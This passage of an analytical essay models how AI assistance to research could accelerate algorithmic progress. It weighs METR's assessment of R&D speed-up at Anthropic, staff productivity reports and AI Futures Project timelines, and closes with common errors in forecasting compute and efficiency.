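Efficiency could also grow faster because AI models do more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms faster. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more researchers or compute. In the notation used here, their condition is

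r × ε × k > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. One more index point increases research effort by a proportion ε.

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. With k at 6.5, ε has to exceed 0.15, so each index point has to make research at least 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, they start from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude. That is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

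Their inputs are slightly inconsistent in the joint model. With k at 6.5, threefold growth in efficiency and fivefold growth in compute would raise the index by 17.6 points a year, not 14. If k is instead chosen in each case to match 14 points, the threshold is 19% in the threefold case and 12% in the 16-fold case, where research has a higher return. The 9% estimate is below both thresholds.

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia, whose figures come from METR's chart, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of ECI before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. AI contributed mainly by helping human researchers, and METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions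 to the most important parts of model training.

If k stayed the same, the whole change has to come from efficiency, since METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. With compute growing fivefold a year throughout, efficiency would now be growing 38-fold a year in the threefold case and about 950-fold in the 16-fold case. The second figure is hard to believe. Perhaps points at the top of the index are now easier to gain, or Anthropic's latest training helps more on benchmarks than on other work. At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold speed-up, efficiency would have to grow 7-fold a year in the threefold case and 60-fold in the 16-fold case.

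The estimated speed-up also depends on which models are included. thezvi notes that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7-fold and that including newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4, according to Globaia. METR thinks the lower figure may be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has been catching up. But 1.4 would be too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

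Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's best internal model believed it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' reasoning, a doubling would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points higher. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models gain about five points in two months, so the return may have been near the threshold. But the figures came from informal polls and interviews, and making engineers 12 times as productive doesn't necessarily make research 12 times as fast, because experiments still take time and compute.

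Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it’s hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he is quoted as saying that so much of the evidence was withheld because it could show other developers how to go faster. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

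METR's result also conflicts with Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, under which progress speeds up only if compute growth does. The rule could still hold if compute for experiments grew faster, even though training compute did not. But if AI is doing much of the research, the rule's assumption that labour doesn't limit research no longer holds. Whitfill and Cunningham both co-wrote METR's assessment, so the three studies are not independent.

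### From time horizons to dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its model around AI speeding up research. The original version uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI would need to automate coding fully. It extrapolates the relation between effective compute and time horizon to a chosen horizon length, then simulates how quickly developers will get there as compute grows and AI speeds up research. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

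Globaia describes the group's update of 10 November 2026, in which six authors entered METR's finding into their model. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Three months earlier, even the author who expected the fastest progress gave less than a 4% chance of progress this fast. All six now expect that in 2027 an AI will be able to do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgement of its best people. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or surpass top human experts at almost every cognitive task before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

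If the speed-up was a one-time change and the new pace holds, AI will make about two years of progress in 2027, measured at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model gives four to five years. According to Globaia, writers at the publication Scheme suggest that one unusually large training run may have caused much of the jump. In that case, they put the real speed-up at 1.2- to 1.5-fold and expect superintelligence around 2030.

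In the joint model, a larger run raises the level of capability once without changing its slope. To add the extra 14 points that Anthropic gained in a year, that run would need about 12 times the compute the trend implies in the threefold case, and about 60 times in the 16-fold case. METR would probably have noticed a departure that large, but a smaller one could still explain part of the jump.

### Common modelling errors

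Parameter count is a poor substitute for C. With k at 5.2, the 22-fold increase in training compute from GPT-4 to Grok 3 adds 16 points to the predicted score. Entering the 1.7-fold increase in parameters instead would add less than three. The same mistake would predict a lower score for a smaller model that was trained for longer.

Forecasters can also easily count efficiency twice. A slope of 8.7 points, taken from the frontier's rise over time, already includes the benefit of better methods. Adding threefold efficiency growth to it raises the forecast from 14 points a year to 24. Multiplying a published growth rate for effective compute by an efficiency rate is the same mistake. So is adding the benefit of cheaper chips to a forecast of compute in FLOP, because cheaper chips are one reason developers can afford more FLOP.

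Efficiency rates for catching up do not belong in a forecast of the frontier. MIRI's higher estimate for catching up is a 60-fold gain a year. If efficiency at the frontier grew that fast, k would be only 2.5, and the index would still rise 10 points a year, down from 14, after compute stopped growing. A forecaster would wrongly conclude that compute hardly matters.

Leaving out a teacher's compute similarly makes f look too small and the follower's methods look too good. Run-time compute can also distort the frontier's slope. Cunningham and colleagues cite older estimates which imply that one ECI point is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more AI labour. By those estimates, using ten times as much compute to answer is equivalent to gaining 8 to 15 points, or about six months to a year of progress at the frontier. The estimates are rough because they combine two studies of different tasks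 and models. Still, forecasters comparing a model that writes long answers with one that writes short ones should hold run-time compute fixed or give it its own term.

Finally, the split between compute and efficiency may not stay constant. A shortage of compute could slow research by limiting experiments, or push developers towards methods that need less of it. AI could also raise the rate of improvement even if compute stopped growing. These possibilities can matter more than the split. If efficiency improves independently of compute, then in the five years after compute stops growing, the index would rise by 28 points in the threefold case and 44 in the 16-fold case. If research is limited by compute, with β equal to 1, it would rise by only about 9 or 10 points in either case.
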